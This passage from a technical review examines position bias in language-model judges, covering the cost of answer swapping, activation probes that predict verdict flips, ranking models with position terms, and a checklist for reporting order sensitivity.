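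| Rationales in each order | Judge calls | Paper towel wins | Tie | Glass of water wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 27% | 66% | 7% |
| 5 | 10 | 66% | 24% | 10% |
| 20 | 40 | 92% | 4% | 3% |

Wang and colleagues did not test this, and they list the omission among their study's limitations. Whitehouse and colleagues took majority votes over 32 verdicts from J1, but with the answers in only one order, which reduces noise but does not remove any preference for one answer position.

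Sampling is also the only way to pool the verdicts from both orders when a judge returns no probabilities. For typed decision models, Lukassen and colleagues recommend averaging the probabilities from both orders, but the language models in their audit returned only text.

### What swapping costs

With *N* pairs, *k* rationales in each order and *T* tokens per rationale, a full swap takes 2*kN* judge calls and produces 2*kNT* tokens. Generating the rationales takes most of the compute for a reasoning judge. If the judge gives only a verdict, the extra output is negligible, and most of the compute goes to reading every pair twice.

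*SLMJury* (2026), which had judges mark single answers as right or wrong, allowed 10 tokens for a quick verdict and 8,192 for a reasoned one. With those limits, comparing 1,000 pairs would cost:

| Method | Judge calls | Maximum output tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Quick verdict, one order | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Quick verdict, both orders | 2,000 | 20,000 |
| Reasoned verdict, one order | 1,000 | 8.2 million |
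| Reasoned verdict, both orders | 2,000 | 16.4 million |
| Five reasoned verdicts in each order | 10,000 | 81.9 million |

Most traces end well before the limit. The last row would total 18 million tokens if each trace were 1,800 tokens long, about the length of RM-R1's on JudgeBench, and 2.7 million at J4R's length of 270.

A cheaper judge can offset the cost of a second run. In Soumik's tests, Gemini 2.5 Flash with a rationale, a rubric and both orders agreed with the human labels 71.0% of the time, at about $0.001 per comparison. Claude Sonnet 4 with the same method agreed 69.5% of the time and cost about 15 times as much, at about $0.015 per comparison. The difference in agreement is well within the margin of error.

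Another way to reduce the number of calls is to run each order once and sample more rationales only for pairs whose verdict flips. If 38% of 1,000 pairs flip, sampling four more rationales in each order for those pairs brings the total to 5,040 calls, compared with 10,000 for sampling five in each order for every pair. However, some pairs will get matching verdicts by chance the first time, and this method never rechecks them.

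### Predicting a flip from one order

Shaik and colleagues tried to identify, without running the second order, which pairs were likely to flip. Their judges were Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, all with thinking off, and Llama-3.1-8B. Each judge wrote brief reasoning, a confidence score from 0 to 100 and a verdict. The researchers recorded each judge's activations just before the verdict and trained a linear classifier, called a probe, to predict whether swapping the answers would change the winner.

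They compared the probe with a baseline that combined six simpler clues:

- the judge's stated confidence
- the difference between the scores the model assigned to the two verdict tokens, with its sign and without it
- the difference in length between the answers, with its sign and without it
- the answer the judge chose

The table gives the AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen pair that flips gets a higher risk score than one that doesn't. Guessing gives 0.5. The researchers trained the MT-bench probes only on JudgeBench.

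| Judge | Flip rate, JudgeBench | Baseline, JudgeBench | Probe, JudgeBench | Probe, MT-bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 50.4% | 0.578 | 0.640 | 0.685 |
| Qwen3-4B | 31.5% | 0.668 | 0.762 | 0.735 |
| Qwen3-8B | 37.3% | 0.776 | 0.850 | 0.853 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40.3% | 0.508 | 0.621 | 0.734 |

The probe beat the baseline for every judge, and its advantage grew to between 0.108 and 0.126 when the researchers compared only pairs on which the judge had made the same choice. This comparison controlled for the judge's choice, which the probe could otherwise have used to predict flips, since a judge that favors the first slot is more likely to flip after choosing the first answer.

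Run-to-run noise does not explain the flips either. On 100 pairs, repeating the same order changed no verdicts, while swapping the answers changed between 19 and 47, depending on the judge. The judges always took the most probable next token, which removes sampling noise.

Shaik and colleagues did not measure how many calls the probe would save. If the risk scores of flipping and non-flipping pairs follow bell curves of equal width, catching 90% of Qwen3-8B's flips on JudgeBench would require swapping roughly 60% of the pairs. For Llama, the estimate is 84%, barely better than the 90% that random selection would require. Even for Qwen3-8B, total calls would fall by only about a fifth, because every pair still needs its first run.

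The method also needs access to activations, which rules out most commercial judges. Its value for reasoning models is unknown, although they could benefit most from not having to generate a second reasoning trace.

### Adding a position term to a ranking

If the goal is to rank models, researchers can estimate a judge's slot preference from a small share of swapped pairs and correct for it everywhere. The usual starting point is the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each model a score and sets the log-odds that one beats another to the difference between their scores. Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *DIAL*, add a position term *b* for each judge:

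log-odds that *i* beats *j* = *s*<sub>i</sub> − *s*<sub>j</sub> + *b* if *i* comes first, or *s*<sub>i</sub> − *s*<sub>j</sub> − *b* if it comes second

In principle, judging one pair of models in both orders is enough to separate *b* from the scores, provided that the judge's comparisons link all the models, directly or through others. The two log-odds for that pair differ by 2*b*. Even this swap is unnecessary if the judge has seen model X before Y, Y before Z, and Z before X, because the scores cancel around the loop and the three log-odds add up to 3*b*. However, the loop method assumes that one score per model exactly accounts for all three comparisons, whereas a swap measures the effect of position directly.

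In practice, one pair would give a very noisy estimate. Cai and colleagues collected more than 410,000 judgments from 21 judges, then tested the method on the five whose verdicts changed most often after a swap. They kept all the judgments in one order and 5% of the swapped copies, so 1,000 pairs would take 1,050 calls instead of 2,000. With a small set of human labels to calibrate the scores, rankings that included a position term predicted human preferences about as well as they did with all the swapped copies. A ranking that pooled the judges and ignored order did much worse.

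The saving depends on each judge having one fixed slot preference. When Cai and colleagues let the preference vary widely between pairs of models in a simulation, the correlation between the estimated and true rankings fell from 0.97 to 0.93. Real judges can even favor opposite slots on different tasks, so a benchmark with several kinds of task may need a separate preference term and some swapped pairs for each. The correction improves the ranking but does not make individual verdicts more reliable.

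### Why balanced orders are not always enough

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *OSCAR*, use a similar model to show that position bias can distort results even when every pair appears in both orders. Their model gives each judge a sensitivity γ, which measures how strongly its preferences respond to differences in quality:

log-odds that the first answer wins = γ(*s*<sub>first</sub> − *s*<sub>second</sub>) + β

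Here β is the judge's preference for the first slot. The full model also has terms for answer length and for whether an answer comes from the judge's own model family.

Suppose a judge picks the first of two equally good answers 90% of the time. Its net preference for the first slot, *D*, is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. If researchers leave out β, the estimated sensitivity for answers of similar quality shrinks by a factor of about:

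1 − *D*² = 1 − 0.64 = 0.36

The judge then seems to have only 36% of its true sensitivity, because a strong slot preference leaves less room for quality to change the verdict in either order. An answer that would win 62% of the time without position bias wins about 94% of the time in the first slot and 15% in the second. Averaging the two orders gives 55% instead of 62%.

Averaging the two orders therefore removes the advantage an answer gets from its position, but not this loss of sensitivity. In data from 18 judges, Llama-4-Scout's estimated sensitivity after swap-and-average was 54% of the estimate from a statistical model with a position term, and gemma-3n-E4B's was 71%. The median was 93% across the 15 judges for which Liu and colleagues could make the comparison.

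This matters when researchers use sensitivity to weight judges or discard the weakest ones. On the UltraFeedback dataset, adding the position term moved Mixtral-8x7B from 19th to 15th of 20 judges. On MT-bench, it moved GPT-4 above claude-v1 to first place among the models being ranked, which matched human votes. But the correction cannot recover a preference that the verdicts do not contain. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B picked the first answer in more than 99% of judgments on swapped pairs, and its estimated sensitivity was zero even with the position term.

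Cai and colleagues prove for their model that, for a single pair, the loss of sensitivity pulls pooled probabilities too close to 50% but does not change the winner. Averaging the log-odds avoids this, and would give the paper towel answer 66% instead of 60%. But it is risky when the judge has written a rationale first, because the rationale can push verdicts close to 0% or 100%. On the log-odds scale, moving from 99.9% to 99.99% counts as much as moving from 50% to 91%, so tiny differences between two such verdicts can decide the result.

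### A reporting checklist

A reader can interpret a judge's order sensitivity only if the report includes the following:

1. The number of pairs the judge saw in both orders, and the rule that combined the results. If the rule dropped any pairs, the report should say how many and give the results with them included.
2. The disagreement rate when the judge repeats the same order. In Ayyagari's small swap test, this was 6.2% in one order and 7.6% in the other for Gemini 2.5 Pro, so a flip rate of 8% for that judge would be mostly noise. The repeats need the same settings as the swaps.
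3. The number of flips toward each slot, separately for each task. This split differed widely between the judges in *BayesJudge*. The R1-distilled Llama that almost always chose the first answer in Liu and colleagues' data had leaned slightly toward the second in the earlier tests on preference datasets.
4. Whether the judge could declare a tie, how often it did, and what happened when it picked a winner in one order and a tie in the other. Accuracy figures should also state how much credit a tie receives.
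5. The reasoning setting, including the prompt for any short explanation, the effort level or token limit, the average length of the traces, the temperature and the number of rationales in each order. *SLMJury* found that models which always think cannot produce valid verdicts without sampling, so a single run in each order tells little about them.
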